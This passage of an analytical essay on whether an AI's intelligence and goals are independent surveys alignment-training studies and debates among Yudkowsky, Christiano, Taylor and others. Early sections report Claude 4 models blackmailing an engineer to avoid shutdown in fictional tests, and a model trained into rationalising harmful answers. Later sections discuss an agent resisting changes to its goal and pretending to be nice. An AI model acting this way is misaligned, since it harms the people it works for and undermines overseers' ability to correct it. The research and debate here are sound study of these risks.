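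Models also pick up dispositions during ordinary development. Kane and colleagues studied Gemma 3, a Google model that expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation. They tested how easily it could learn various behaviours by letting fine-tuning change only a fraction of the parameters it normally adjusts. Changing 5% of them was enough for Gemma to express distress about as strongly as it did after unrestricted fine-tuning. Learning to answer in Greek or to mention birds in almost every sentence required changing at least 25%. A model's existing tendencies, even ones its developers don't know about, can therefore make some dispositions much easier to install than others.

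### Installing a whole character

Companies want to give their models something much broader than risk aversion. Anthropic has written a constitution for its Claude models, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to train the models to act on it. In earlier fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that safety training had not covered such situations, so the models fell back on what they had learned about AI from ordinary text, including science fiction.

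Training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI declined similar temptations reduced the rate of misconduct in three such tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A far smaller set of conversations, in which the AI gave careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked at least as well. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

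Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour can work better than showing it good behaviour alone. They also found that the models gave different answers about "Claude's" beliefs than about their own, so they hadn't fully identified with the character. The trained models behaved much better, but their 19% blackmail rate is still high.

OpenAI had less success with documents. In its *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 fictional documents about AIs that chose to behave well, a second copy on as many documents about AIs that behaved badly, and a third on neither. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding and reasoning. The copies differed as expected on questions close to the documents, but their average scores were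 not significantly different on more realistic tests, in which the models acted as agents. On a test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on documents about bad AIs scored better than the one trained on documents about good AIs.

### Whether the installed character lasts

Whether a chosen character survives further training seems to depend partly on what the training rewards. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but their tasks were aimed at harmlessness and so reinforced what the documents taught. OpenAI's tasks were neutral, and the effect of its documents largely disappeared. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested rewards that oppose the character.

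Researchers gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b a constitution with five rules. Three were serious (avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation), and two were arbitrary preferences for six listed cheeses and for America. After training on documents, examples and rewards, the model almost always chose a listed cheese over its European rivals and an American company over a foreign one. The original model rarely did either. A preference between cheeses is about as pointless as wanting sand counted, and the researchers could install it reliably.

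The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps of training. The models with the constitution had reached 60% by then, and about the same rate as the original after 120 steps. In their written reasoning, they now argued before 92% of their harmful answers that their rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way before only 34% of its harmful answers. Continuing to reward the models for following the constitution on other prompts slowed the change, but the rate still reached 65%. The preference for America often weakened as well, although the models kept some of what they had learned about honesty.

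Installing a goal earlier in training may make it last longer. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), part of an effort to instil concern for animals, cites a finding by Ji and colleagues that further fine-tuning quickly erases behaviour learned in earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from a model's original training is much more robust. But developers have the least precise control over the original training, because it uses vast amounts of text written for other purposes.

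For these reasons, current methods fall well short of value loadability. They can train models toward a wide variety of targets, but the results depend on the model's existing tendencies and on what later training rewards. Forethought's article *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* suggests that training will favour values that are easy to teach, perhaps because they come up often early in training, concern things the model observes directly, or are already common in the text it first learned from. If so, the goals most likely to be out of reach would be complicated ones that nobody can easily check, much as Christiano suspects.

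The experiments have not yet tested goals of that kind. Dhoot and colleagues used a copy of the model that could already play the character, Sheshadri and colleagues had another AI act out the behaviours, and Khursheed and colleagues relied on an AI judge to recognize answers that followed the constitution. Each method needed a system that could already demonstrate or recognize the disposition. There might be no such system for a superintelligence that had to care about people's welfare in situations no human or existing AI understands. Kutasov and colleagues, whose results are among the most encouraging, still describe aligning superintelligent AI as an unsolved problem.

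## The strong thesis: no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself

Engineers may struggle to give a model a chosen goal because of their training methods, or because the goal is inherently hard to combine with high intelligence. The strong thesis concerns only the second possibility. *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that any method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others, and treats this as a separate matter. If the strong thesis is true, engineers who understood intelligence completely and could write out any mind they liked could build a superintelligence that wanted only paperclips without making it larger, slower or less reliable. The only added difficulty would come from whatever makes paperclips hard to produce.

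### What the strong thesis adds

The strong thesis claims more than the existence of an agent that pursues a tractable goal. In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky writes that this agent need not be "twisted or complicated or inefficient", or have any odd defect in its ability to reflect on itself. He summarizes this as "Goal-directed agents are as tractable as their goals."

Suppose a function gives each outcome a score, such as the number of paperclips in it. To steer the world towards high scores, an agent has to predict the score that a policy would lead to and search for policies with high predicted scores. The strong thesis holds that the agent's thinking need not involve any other difficulty.

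Yudkowsky also describes a discovery that would refute the strong thesis. It might turn out that a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake would notice how pointless they are unless its designers gave it a blind spot, and that the blind spot would impair its reasoning elsewhere. A superintelligence that made paperclips only for payment would need no blind spot, so it could be far more intelligent. If the blind spot only made the first mind a tenth slower at every level of intelligence, the strong thesis would be false but the weak thesis could still be true. If it capped that mind's intelligence, the weak thesis would also be false, because it covers agents of arbitrarily high intelligence.

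### Which difficulties belong to the goal

Yudkowsky judges whether a goal is tractable by imagining aliens who pay people to achieve it. If they offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make many of them.

Now suppose the aliens instead pay people to make the SHA-512 hash of the universe's complete quantum state all zeros as often as possible. SHA-512 is a standard computer function that turns any data into a string of 512 ones and zeros, and changing one digit of the data scrambles the whole string. There are about 10^154 possible strings, and nobody could predict how any action would change the result. However much the aliens paid, no plan would seem better than any other. An agent that wanted the zeros for their own sake would be just as helpless as the people the aliens hired, so its failure would not count against the strong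 thesis.

Tractability also depends on the agent pursuing the goal. Yudkowsky's test concerns what "a superintelligent version of you" could work out, so a goal that no one alive today can achieve, such as curing every cancer, may still be tractable for the kind of agent the thesis is about.

Only the search for outward actions counts as the goal's own difficulty. A paperclip maximizer has to think about mines, furnaces and shipping, but it also has to work out how to keep wanting paperclips and what kind of successor would want them too. Suppose that finding good plans takes 100 units of computing whether the goal is paperclips or kindness, that a kind machine needs no extra computing to keep its goal, and that a paperclip maximizer needs 40 more units to keep its own. If those 40 units counted as part of the difficulty of paperclips, the agent would be exactly as tractable as its goal,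 and no discovery of this sort could refute the thesis. Yudkowsky leaves them out so that the thesis can be false. They then count as extra difficulty, which the strong thesis says does not exist.

He needs to state this rule separately because the comparison with hired workers could hide a difficulty specific to wanting paperclips. People working for the aliens would also want to hand the work over to machines, and if machines that want paperclips were hard to keep stable, the hired workers would have the same trouble with them. The work would then be equally difficult in both cases, so the comparison would not reveal the problem.

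The thesis allows for particular designs, such as AIXI-tl, that cannot pursue some goals, because it requires only that, for each goal, some possible design can pursue it. People often overlook this. *orthogonality is expensive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the thesis as the claim that an AI's goals and its core intelligence "can be cleanly factored apart". A commenter replied that the familiar thesis is about whether, for any goal, there is a possible AI that will try to carry it out. The commenter argued that even if combining a dumb industrial control system with a smart and friendly AI were safe, a smart industrial control system that came about in some other way could still be dangerous.

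The strong thesis is hard to test by experiment. If a laboratory found that its neural networks lost a fifth of their ability whenever it trained them to pursue an odd goal, this would show a loss only for those networks and that training, and a defender could reply that some other design avoids it. To refute the strong thesis, a critic needs a reason why every design must lose ability.

### The argument from payment

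The aliens also supply Yudkowsky's main argument that wanting a strange thing adds no difficulty. It has five steps:

1. If the aliens paid enough for each paperclip, people, or a superintelligent version of them, could work out how to make a great many.
2. To do so, they would mainly have to answer two factual questions: how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and how to find a policy that produces many.
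3. The answers do not depend on why anyone asks.
4. Some possible mind could therefore answer the same questions and act directly on the answers, because it wants paperclips and not payment.
5. That mind could be at least as good at making paperclips as those who do it for pay.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of a person who must sell tiny titanium cubes to feed their family. Titanium melts at the same temperature whether or not this person finds the cubes boring, and they won't quit out of boredom to do something else unless that would also feed the family.

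The fourth step is that for every mind able to calculate how to produce cubes for a large enough payment, there is another with "those calculations hooked right into the action system". The fifth follows if nothing goes wrong in the rewiring. The new mind saves some effort because it need not consider whether the aliens will keep their promise or how to spend the money, and it has no reason to stop once it is rich.

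The argument starts from a mind that the aliens could hire, so it assumes that a superintelligence with some ordinary goal is possible and extends this to other tractable goals. That assumption is fair in a debate about what superintelligences would want. It is more doubtful whether a mind can replace a reason for pursuing paperclips with a basic desire for them without added difficulty.

### Pursuing a goal and holding it

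Geraschenko commented on the Arbital article that the argument from payment seemed to him to be about how hard it is to accomplish various goals, not how hard it is to hold them. A surgeon can spend a day doing whatever a paranoid patient's fears require, and do it well, without being able to live with those fears. Similarly, a superintelligence could be brilliant at making paperclips for pay even if no superintelligence could want paperclips above all else and stay brilliant.

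Holding a goal could hinder an agent in at least three ways. An agent with a narrow desire might neglect skills that other agents enjoy for their own sake. It might have to use resources to protect its goal from change. It might also struggle to decide what its goal requires when there is nobody else to settle the matter.

Yudkowsky answers the worry about neglected skills by appealing to instrumental convergence. Anyone who predicts that a paperclip maximizer will ignore electromagnetism because it has no curiosity is claiming to know a better policy for making paperclips than the agent does, which is to study electromagnetism for a while. An agent at least as clever as the critic would also see this and do the research. For the same reason, it would know when to pretend to be nice.

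Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* ("terminal" is Yudkowsky's word for "final") develops this reply by comparing a paperclip maker with a rival that wants resources for their own sake. The paperclip maker needs matter, so it explores space. To do that it builds probes, gathers titanium for them, lays rails for the cart that carries the titanium, and at some point moves the left controller upward. It must choose steps that won't wreck the later ones. The rival needs nearly the same chain of steps. Most of the thinking goes into how to build any kind of probe, and the rival skips only the final check that the matter can become paperclips.

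The agent also doesn't have to make that check at every step. Someone laying rails can mostly forget what the cart is for. The check matters only for unusual choices, such as whether to build an independent superintelligence whose only goal is to lay rails. If, for example, one decision in a thousand needs a check that takes as much thought as ten ordinary decisions, checking adds about 1% to the agent's thinking.

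The article also compares the agent with chess programs. A program could contain competing parts, one that always protects the queen and another that always controls the centre, which bid against each other for the right to move. Historically this has been less efficient than evaluating each move by its effect on the chance of winning the game, as the best programs do. Planning around a distant final result is therefore a normal part of competence, and changing that result should not make the plan much harder to find.

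This is a good answer to the claim that narrow desires make agents neglect useful skills. It is weaker against the worry that protecting a goal limits an agent. Like Gandhi with the pill, a paperclip maximizer has a reason to refuse changes to its goal. But Geraschenko points out that this shows only that such an agent will try to preserve its preferences, not that it can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. An agent with circular preferences might also defend them, and it would remain easy to exploit for as long as it succeeded. Protecting a goal can therefore limit an agent, and the argument from payment does not show that a paperclip maximizer would avoid this.

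*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* makes this a claim about how much computation a goal requires. The essay accepts that a paperclip maximizer can do science and gather resources as a means to making paperclips. It argues that the agent must also keep its idea of a paperclip coherent as its picture of physics changes, keep treating the goal as final after learning that it was an accident of training, and reject changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable. Competing agents that want only greater intelligence would not have these burdens.

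The hired superintelligence would also have to translate "paperclip" into the terms of its best physics to earn its money, so this part of the difficulty belongs to the goal. But a hired maker of paperclips can ask the aliens whether a sheet of paper held by static electricity comes with a paperclip, and their answer settles what it will be paid for. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has nobody to ask and would have to settle the question by its own standard, which might not cover the case. The other two burdens, remaining devoted to an accidental goal and refusing useful changes, fall only on the agent that holds the goal, so they would count against the strong thesis if they turned out to be substantial.

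The essay doesn't estimate how large these difficulties are. Yudkowsky's side can counter with an argument from ignorance. Researchers have already described very slow agents that keep any goal stably. Someone who thinks all AIs will end up valuing sapient life must therefore claim that engineers can speed up the calculation of which policies protect sapient life, but never the calculation of which policies make the most paperclips. That claim sounds arbitrary, though it would be less so if some kinds of goals suited efficient methods better than others.

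### How much loss the strong thesis can bear

The strong thesis as written allows no extra difficulty, but Yudkowsky seems to have had something looser in mind. Christiano (2015) wrote on Arbital that he was surprised by how confident readers were in the thesis, and Yudkowsky asked whether the two of them understood it the same way. Yudkowsky counted it as true if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about 100% as technologically sophisticated.

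Christiano had assumed that 95% efficiency was not enough. He had in mind asymptotic equivalence, in which the agent's efficiency approaches 100% as it becomes more sophisticated. He also thought cognitive efficiency was the more interesting measure. Two civilizations might both end up with the best solar panels that physics permits, even if one needed much more thought to design them.

The same agent can meet one standard and fail the other. For simplicity, efficiency here means the share of an agent's computing power that is not used to hold its goal. The table compares a machine that performs 10^15 operations per second with one that performs 10^20.

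| Cost of holding the goal | Smaller machine loses | Larger machine loses | 95% standard | Asymptotic standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant 5% share | 5% | 5% | Just met | Not met |
| A fixed 10^14 operations per second | 10% | 0.0001% | Met only by the larger machine | Met |
| A share that doubles with each tenfold increase in power | 1% | 32% | Met only by the smaller machine | Not met |

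A fixed overhead hardly matters to anyone worried about superintelligence, because it becomes negligible as machines grow. An overhead that takes a rising share of the machine's capacity is the most serious kind of failure. If the share kept rising, it would eventually take up the machine's whole capacity, and the weak thesis would fail too. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about the case where the share is constant.

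*If Anyone Builds It* makes an even looser claim, that pursuing a goal for its own sake is "almost never that much harder" than pursuing it for instrumental reasons. That would be compatible with a constant loss of 5%, and possibly a larger one. Christiano told Yudkowsky that 99% confidence was far too high even for a version that allowed 50% efficiency, though he would call that version "very likely". So they disagreed less about whether a formidable paperclip maximizer is possible than about whether anyone knows enough to rule out a modest loss.

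### Where a loss might come from

Yudkowsky suggested two things Christiano might be worried about. One was that superintelligences might be able to optimize only something like an internal reward, not anything in the outside world. The other was that no efficient agent with a single goal could be very large or improve itself. Christiano replied on Arbital that he could not see a meaningful difference between them given how little anyone understood, and he gave three examples of his own.

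In one, a powerful mind contains many internal processes, some of which are good mainly at spreading themselves. These processes compete like departments in a company, and the mind needs constant effort to keep them working for its overall goal. An agent that wants only to reproduce and expand its influence could put less effort into this, because it can let its character drift towards whatever spreads best, whereas a paperclip maximizer that did so would risk losing its goal.

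As another example, some useful algorithms might work by optimizing what an agent senses. An agent that cares about things beyond its senses might then have to spend a constant fraction of its resources redirecting those algorithms. Christiano suspected this might be the same problem in different words. It would also explain why engineers could make efficient versions of agents with some goals and not others, a difference that Yudkowsky treats as arbitrary in his argument about slow agents.

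His last example concerns how much of a mind has to depend on its goal. The literal form of the thesis seems to require huge internal computations that are mostly independent of the agent's goal, so that the same machinery can serve any goal. Christiano imagines a system that devotes 0.0000001% of its storage to its goal, which is one bit in a billion. On average, a component of that system would have to hold about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, to contain one bit about the goal, so smaller components would have to be generic.

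Generic components may not be steerable towards a goal only at a late stage, in which case behaviour at some middle level must already reflect the goal. Agents with complicated goals would then have to do at least slightly more work than agents with simple ones. A designer could try to avoid this by specifying a complicated goal indirectly, as in "I want whatever is written in the envelope over there". But even that short instruction may be longer than the simplest goals, so every component that carried it would still have to do some extra work.

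The Arbital article on instrumental goals replies to part of this. In its example, an agent devoted to people's flourishing has to do 5% more computing to check its strategies, for instance to make sure that none of its own calculations are sentient. The agent would accept this, because assistants that needed 5% less computing but hoarded resources and never gave them back would be useless to it, so it would never build them. This explains why a sensible agent would accept the extra computing, but doesn't show that none is needed. The reply also concerns assistants that the agent decides to build, whereas Christiano's self-spreading processes could arise without anyone's decision.

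Christiano did not claim that any of his examples was likely, and his doubts about the thesis did not depend on them. He had already noted in his first comment that most plausible failures of the thesis would be bad news.

### A race with a 5% handicap

In the comment where he guessed at Christiano's worries, Yudkowsky also questioned whether a 5% loss in cognitive efficiency would matter much. He thought that an AI that served human values, if it were 95% as cognitively efficient as its rivals and had equal technology, should not fall behind in colonizing other galaxies or in a race to take over the world. Christiano called the loss "regrettable but certainly not catastrophic" and illustrated this with a simple model.

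Two projects compete, and the more productive one takes over the world. Productivity depends partly on luck, which follows a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of a factor of two, so one standard deviation of good luck doubles a project's productivity and one of bad luck halves it. Christiano estimated that a project with a 5% handicap would have about a 48% chance of being ahead.

The calculation is easiest in doublings, because each standard deviation of luck is then one doubling:

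- A project at 95% productivity is behind by log₂(1/0.95), or about 0.074 doublings.
- Both projects have their own luck. The standard deviation of the difference between them is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.414 doublings.
- The handicap is therefore 0.074/1.414, or about 0.052 standard deviations of that difference.
- A normally distributed quantity exceeds its average by at least 0.052 standard deviations about 47.9% of the time.

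The handicap lowers the project's chances by only about two percentage points because luck has a much larger effect in this model. Changing the assumptions in the directions Christiano mentions makes the loss more serious.

| Version of the race | Chance that the handicapped project wins | Chance with no handicap |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's race | 48% | 50% |
| Luck varies by a factor of 1.1, not 2 | 35% | 50% |
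| The average of 100 rounds decides, with fresh luck in each | 30% | 50% |
| Ten projects compete, one with the handicap | 8.9% | 10% |
| Two projects compete, one at 50% efficiency | 24% | 50% |

In the race between ten projects, the handicapped one loses about a ninth of its chance of winning, compared with about a twenty-fifth in the race between two. Beating nine others usually takes very good luck, and a small handicap reduces the chance of an extreme result by a larger fraction than the chance of a moderate one.

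Christiano regarded a winner-takes-all race as the best case for an inefficient project. After combining the result with his other views, he put the harm at perhaps tenths of a percent, and expected that even a little coordination between countries could avoid it. The model also takes the 5% as given. In practice, Christiano worried more that people make sloppy arguments that one approach is 10% as effective as another when it is 0.0001% as effective. In his two-project race, an agent at 10% efficiency would win about once in a hundred attempts, and one at 0.0001% would practically never win. He therefore thought it more productive to aim for asymptotic equivalence unless it proved unattainable, even though a loss of 5% would do little harm.

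### Measuring the extra difficulty in bits

"Difficulty" can also mean the length of the program that an agent requires. Jessica Taylor, a critic of the strong thesis, restates it roughly as an equation:

length of the agent ≈ length of its intelligence + length of its goal + a constant.

Each length is that of the shortest program that would do the job, and the constant covers the code that joins the parts. Suppose the intelligence takes 1,000,000 bits, the joining code 1,000, a definition of paperclips 2,000, and a definition of people's welfare 80,000. The paperclip maximizer then takes 1,003,000 bits and the benevolent AI 1,081,000. The strong thesis allows this difference of 78,000 bits because the benevolent AI's goal is longer by the same amount.

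It would count against the strong thesis if the shortest possible paperclip maximizer of that intelligence took 1,050,000 bits. That is 47,000 more than the equation predicts, and the extra bits might be code that stops the machine from recognizing how pointless paperclips are.

An agent could also be shorter than the equation predicts. A mind that already understands people might define their welfare by pointing to that knowledge, which would take 10,000 bits instead of 80,000. Taylor counts this kind of overlap against the strong thesis because it makes some combinations of intelligence and goal more natural than others. The overlap does break the equation, but Yudkowsky denies only that a goal adds difficulty of its own, and here the overlap would reduce the difficulty by 70,000 bits.

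A program's length also has little to do with its speed. The planner that simulates every possible plan from outside its world has a very short program but needs an enormous amount of computing. If Christiano's self-spreading processes are a real problem, a paperclip maximizer could match Taylor's equation exactly and still use 5% of its computing to control its own parts.

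## Whether goals and beliefs separate as the strong thesis requires

Taylor's equation adds the length of an agent's intelligence to the length of its goal. This treats the two as separate parts of a mind, so the goal stays the same as the agent becomes more intelligent. Taylor doubts that minds divide up this way. In 2024 she proposed an alternative, the obliqueness thesis, which holds that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's goals without leading all agents to the same ones.

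Suppose three AIs of modest ability want to count sand, calculate pi and make people happy, and all three become far more intelligent. If the strong thesis is true, keeping these goals need not put them at any disadvantage. Under what Taylor calls the diagonality thesis, final goals converge to a point as intelligence increases, so all three end up wanting the same thing. She rejects this because the mathematics of ideal agents leaves open the choice of utility function and of starting beliefs about matters nobody can test. She expects each AI's goal to change in its own direction. She roughly guesses that intelligence and values are 3 degrees apart, which is almost diagonal, though she admits it is unclear what that figure measures.

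The strong thesis can hold even if a mind has no separate parts for goals and beliefs. If one neural network is trained to play chess and another to play Go, the whole of each network will reflect its game. Nobody could turn the chess player into a Go player by replacing one component, but this does not make either network a worse player. An argument against separate parts therefore weakens the strong thesis only if it also shows that some goals make an agent slower, larger or less reliable than the goals themselves require.

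### Limited minds and consistent goals

The agents in the formulas have perfectly consistent beliefs and preferences. An ideal Bayesian assigns a probability to every possible state of the world and updates them all correctly as evidence arrives. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function. Real agents can only approximate this ideal because they have to leave most possibilities unexamined.

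Taylor infers that agents of low intelligence will usually be far from the ideal. Highly intelligent agents should come close to it, because others can exploit an agent with inconsistent preferences, such as Geraschenko's agent that pays to go round in a circle. Low intelligence would therefore fit awkwardly with perfectly consistent values, as would high intelligence with very inconsistent ones. She counts this against the strong thesis and thinks it also casts doubt on the weak one, since inconsistent values may limit how intelligent an agent can become.

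The argument links intelligence to the consistency of an agent's goals, but has few implications for their content. A preference for counting more grains of sand rather than fewer is already perfectly consistent, so an agent with that preference would have no reason to abandon it as it became more consistent. Against the weak thesis, the argument rules out only self-contradictory goals, which defenders of that thesis had already given up. It does more to weaken the evidence for the strong thesis. A formula that accepts any utility function assumes a mind that can use one exactly, so it cannot show that limited minds could pursue every goal equally well.

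Taylor models a limited mind with logical induction, an algorithm that estimates how likely mathematical statements are to be true before anyone has proved or refuted them. It runs a betting market in which a growing number of programs trade on the statements, and a theorem prover settles the bets. The algorithm could run on a computer, but it would be far too slow to be useful. Some statements can never be proved or refuted, and their prices can end up at almost any value, but the prices must still be consistent with one another.

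Suppose a sand-counter's goal is part of such a market, which trades on statements about what counts as a grain. At first the market gives a 60% probability that coral fragments count and a 30% probability that shell fragments do, although the first statement implies the second. A trader can sell a one-dollar bet on coral for 60 cents and buy a one-dollar bet on shell for 30 cents. If the trader has to pay out on coral, the bet on shell pays out too, so the trader keeps at least 30 cents. Such trades continue until shell is at least as probable as coral. The agent's view of its goal has then changed only because it thought for longer, and logic alone did not determine whether the price of shell should rise or the price of coral should fall.

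This is a plausible account of how a vague goal might change under reflection, but a precise goal leaves less to revise. If the designers define a grain with a short program that measures particles, there is little left for the market to change. Logical induction is also only one algorithm, and the strong thesis requires only that some design works. Taylor reports that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, tried to find a Bayesian interpretation of logical induction and failed. Their failure is a reason to doubt that beliefs and values divide neatly in limited minds, but not a reason to think that wanting sand takes more resources than wanting anything else.

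She adds that the parts of a design may not stay separate. If an AI forms its beliefs by searching through huge numbers of programs, it may find one that has its own aims and takes over the agent. Researchers call such programs optimization daemons, and they resemble the self-spreading processes that Christiano described. They would count against the strong thesis if they were harder to keep out under some goals than under others. Christiano suggested a way this could happen, but Taylor's argument concerns only naive designs.

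### Trading beliefs against goals

Taylor also argues that beliefs and goals are interchangeable to some extent, because two agents can differ in both and still always act alike. An ideal agent chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ P(w) × U(a, w),

where P(w) is the probability of world w, U(a, w) is the value of what the action leads to in that world, and the sum runs over all the worlds. Now pick any positive number k(w) for each world, multiply the probabilities by it and divide the utilities by it:

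P′(w) = k(w) × P(w) / Z and U′(a, w) = U(a, w) / k(w),

where Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In each product the two k's cancel, so the new expected utility is the old one divided by Z. Dividing every score by the same positive number does not change which is highest, so an agent with P′ and U′ makes the same choices as an agent with P and U.

A sand-counting AI has time to visit only one end of a beach after a storm. In world A, the storm left all the sand in the north, where the AI can count 100 million grains. In world B, the sand is in the south, where it can count 240 million. The first AI in the table thinks A is three times as likely as B and values every grain equally. For the second AI, k is 1 in world A and 3 in world B.

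| | Probability of A | Probability of B | Value of going north in A | Value of going south in B | Expected utility of north | Expected utility of south |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 0.75 | 0.25 | 100 | 240 | 75 | 60 |
| Second AI | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 80 | 50 | 40 |

Both AIs go north, and they still make the same choice after seeing new evidence. If they find a clue that is twice as likely in world B, the first AI's scores for north and south become 60 and 96, and the second's become about 33 and 53, so both go south. Someone who saw only their choices could never tell whether an AI was confident about the storm or cared less about grains in world B.

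Taylor thinks the strong thesis is unlikely to hold for beliefs, since intelligence changes them, and infers that it is also unlikely to hold for goals. She considers this weaker than her argument about limited minds, and notes the obvious reply that intelligence determines how an agent should update its beliefs but leaves much about its starting probabilities open. The trade in the table changes only those probabilities, which may be as free as goals are. If so, the formula gives no reason to think that intelligence restricts goals. She answers that the reply needs a clean division between beliefs that change on reflection and beliefs that don't, which she doubts exists in a limited mind. The argument therefore depends on her case about logical induction.

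The second AI also has a rather strange goal, because it values a grain in world B at a third of a grain in world A, though the grains are the same. No utility function that depends only on the number of grains could produce this, so the trade turns a simple goal into a more complicated one. This would matter for inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour, but it doesn't make the simple goal any harder to hold.

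The exchange has some bearing on Yudkowsky's argument from payment. As Taylor points out, he asks readers to imagine an odd belief, that aliens pay for paperclips, in place of an odd desire. As a worker with this belief became more intelligent, it would revise its opinions about which aliens are honest and what they would accept as a paperclip. If beliefs and desires are interchangeable, she suggests, something similar should happen to an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake. Defenders can reply that such an agent has no aliens to form opinions about, though it still has to decide what a paperclip is.

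### Goals in a changing picture of the world

An agent has to state its goal in terms of its picture of what the world contains, and a more intelligent agent will tend to have a more realistic picture. Taylor argues that intelligence and goals are therefore correlated. People evolved desires for food and social acceptance without knowing any physics, and some who learn physics come to feel that free will and morality are fake, which leaves them unsure how their old values apply.

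The problem of carrying a goal over to a new picture of the world is called ontology identification. One approach is to find a function f that translates each state s of the world, as the new picture describes it, into the terms of the old picture. The agent then uses the new utility function

U_new(s) = U_old(f(s)).

For a sand-counter that has learned to see the beach as atoms, f would take an arrangement of atoms and return a number of grains. This is easy for most arrangements, but if salt has cemented two grains together, f must return either one or two, and the sand-counter's old concept of a grain may not determine which. Taylor has studied the problem and finds the known solutions unsatisfying, including those in a MIRI paper on it. She suspects that paperclips are a natural thing to care about at roughly human intelligence and become less natural above it.

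A change in beliefs does not seem to change goals automatically. In a discussion of *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, one commenter observed that physics students don't usually change their taste in art after a course on quantum mechanics. Another replied that people who start or stop believing in God often change their goals a great deal. The difference may be that paintings, like sand, still have an obvious place in the new worldview, while a wish to please God no longer refers to anything once someone stops believing.

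Taylor thinks the argument may also count against the weak thesis if some values are incompatible with a realistic picture of the world. But nobody could earn the aliens' money by supplying something that doesn't exist, so such goals were never tractable. For other goals, a hired superintelligence would also need f, so the only extra work for an agent without an employer is settling the borderline cases alone. It could do this easily with an arbitrary rule, such as always counting cemented grains as one. The result might disappoint whoever gave it the goal, so the problem is more serious for people who want an AI to hold human values than for the strong thesis.

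Taylor also suggests that intelligent agents notice symmetries and adjust their values to respect them. For instance, someone who believes that staying the same person requires keeping the same atoms may drop this belief on learning that physics doesn't distinguish identical configurations. She points out that people who have thought longer about these questions are more likely to accept such arguments. But those people presumably already wanted their values to be coherent and natural. A superintelligent sand-counter might see that grains of sand and salt are alike in every philosophically relevant respect, and still not start counting salt without some further desire, perhaps for even-handedness.

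Finally, some goals take fewer bits to specify because they reuse parts of the mind the agent already has, such as its knowledge of people. Her example is a mind that thinks by building algebraic structures and finding analogies between them and the world. It needs fewer bits to state a goal about such structures. If each bit saved doubles a program's weight, as in AIXI's starting beliefs, saving 20 bits makes a combination of mind and goal about a million times more likely. This is a strong objection to the view that intelligence and goals are unrelated. But making goals about algebra easier to specify doesn't make goals about sand harder, so Yudkowsky's strong thesis still stands.

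### The cost of being able to want anything

Keeping a goal separate can also take extra resources. The forum post that described the thesis as a claim about goals and intelligence being "cleanly factored apart" summarized a longer essay of the same name, *orthogonality is expensive*, which a researcher writing as Beren had published by June 2023. Beren distinguishes orthogonality in design, meaning that people can construct an AI for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, meaning that a single AI can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. The essay is about the resources that switching requires. Beren originally made this distinction in a footnote, but agreed to move it into the main text after a commenter objected that design was the core of the thesis.

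Agents can change goals most easily when they have three separate components: a world model that predicts the consequences of actions, a reward function that ranks those consequences, and a planner that finds the plan with the best ones. Replacing the reward function gives the agent a new goal and leaves the rest unchanged. But planning is slow. An agent that has ten options at each step and looks six steps ahead must simulate a million futures for every decision. A trained network that goes straight from a situation to an action might need only one calculation. If training this network takes a billion calculations, it will have saved that many after about 1,000 decisions. When the goal changes, however, the network may be useless, and engineers would need another billion calculations to train a new one.

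Engineers can reduce the resources an agent needs further by letting it ignore facts that are irrelevant to its goal. Beren cites the original deep Q-learning systems, which learned only what helped them earn their reward. A fully flexible agent must learn and store information that might matter for any of a vast range of goals, and it cannot exploit the patterns of one task. Beren therefore expects real AIs to fall between complete flexibility and complete specialization. How quickly the required resources grow with flexibility may help determine whether the future contains a few general AIs or many specialized ones. A commenter suggested that models trained on huge amounts of human text are a partial exception, because they can pursue almost any goal a person might plausibly have.

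None of this makes it harder to build an agent that permanently counts sand. It never needs to switch goals, so it can specialize as fully as any other agent. A reply to the summary on *orthogonality is expensive* accepts most of Beren's argument for this reason. If two superintelligences have equal computing power, and one has a goal about metals and the other a goal about prime numbers, each will know more about its own subject, but both can exist. Beren's argument would affect the strong thesis if some goals were harder to specialize in than others. This may be so, since a goal with frequent feedback is easier to train for than one whose results take decades to appear, but Beren does not argue this.

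The AI researcher Nora Belrose, in a discussion on LessWrong, calls the strong thesis "pretty obviously false" because knowledge and skills are not value-neutral. She argues that some goals are much harder than others to instil in an AI because the relevant training data are harder to find. There are plenty of records of people trying to make money, for example, but very few of people trying to count all the sand on an island. Yudkowsky and Soares already accept that methods of growing AIs favour some preferences. Belrose's argument would refute the strong thesis only if the shortage of data also handicapped engineers who understood intelligence well enough to design the AI directly.

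### Which goals survive competition

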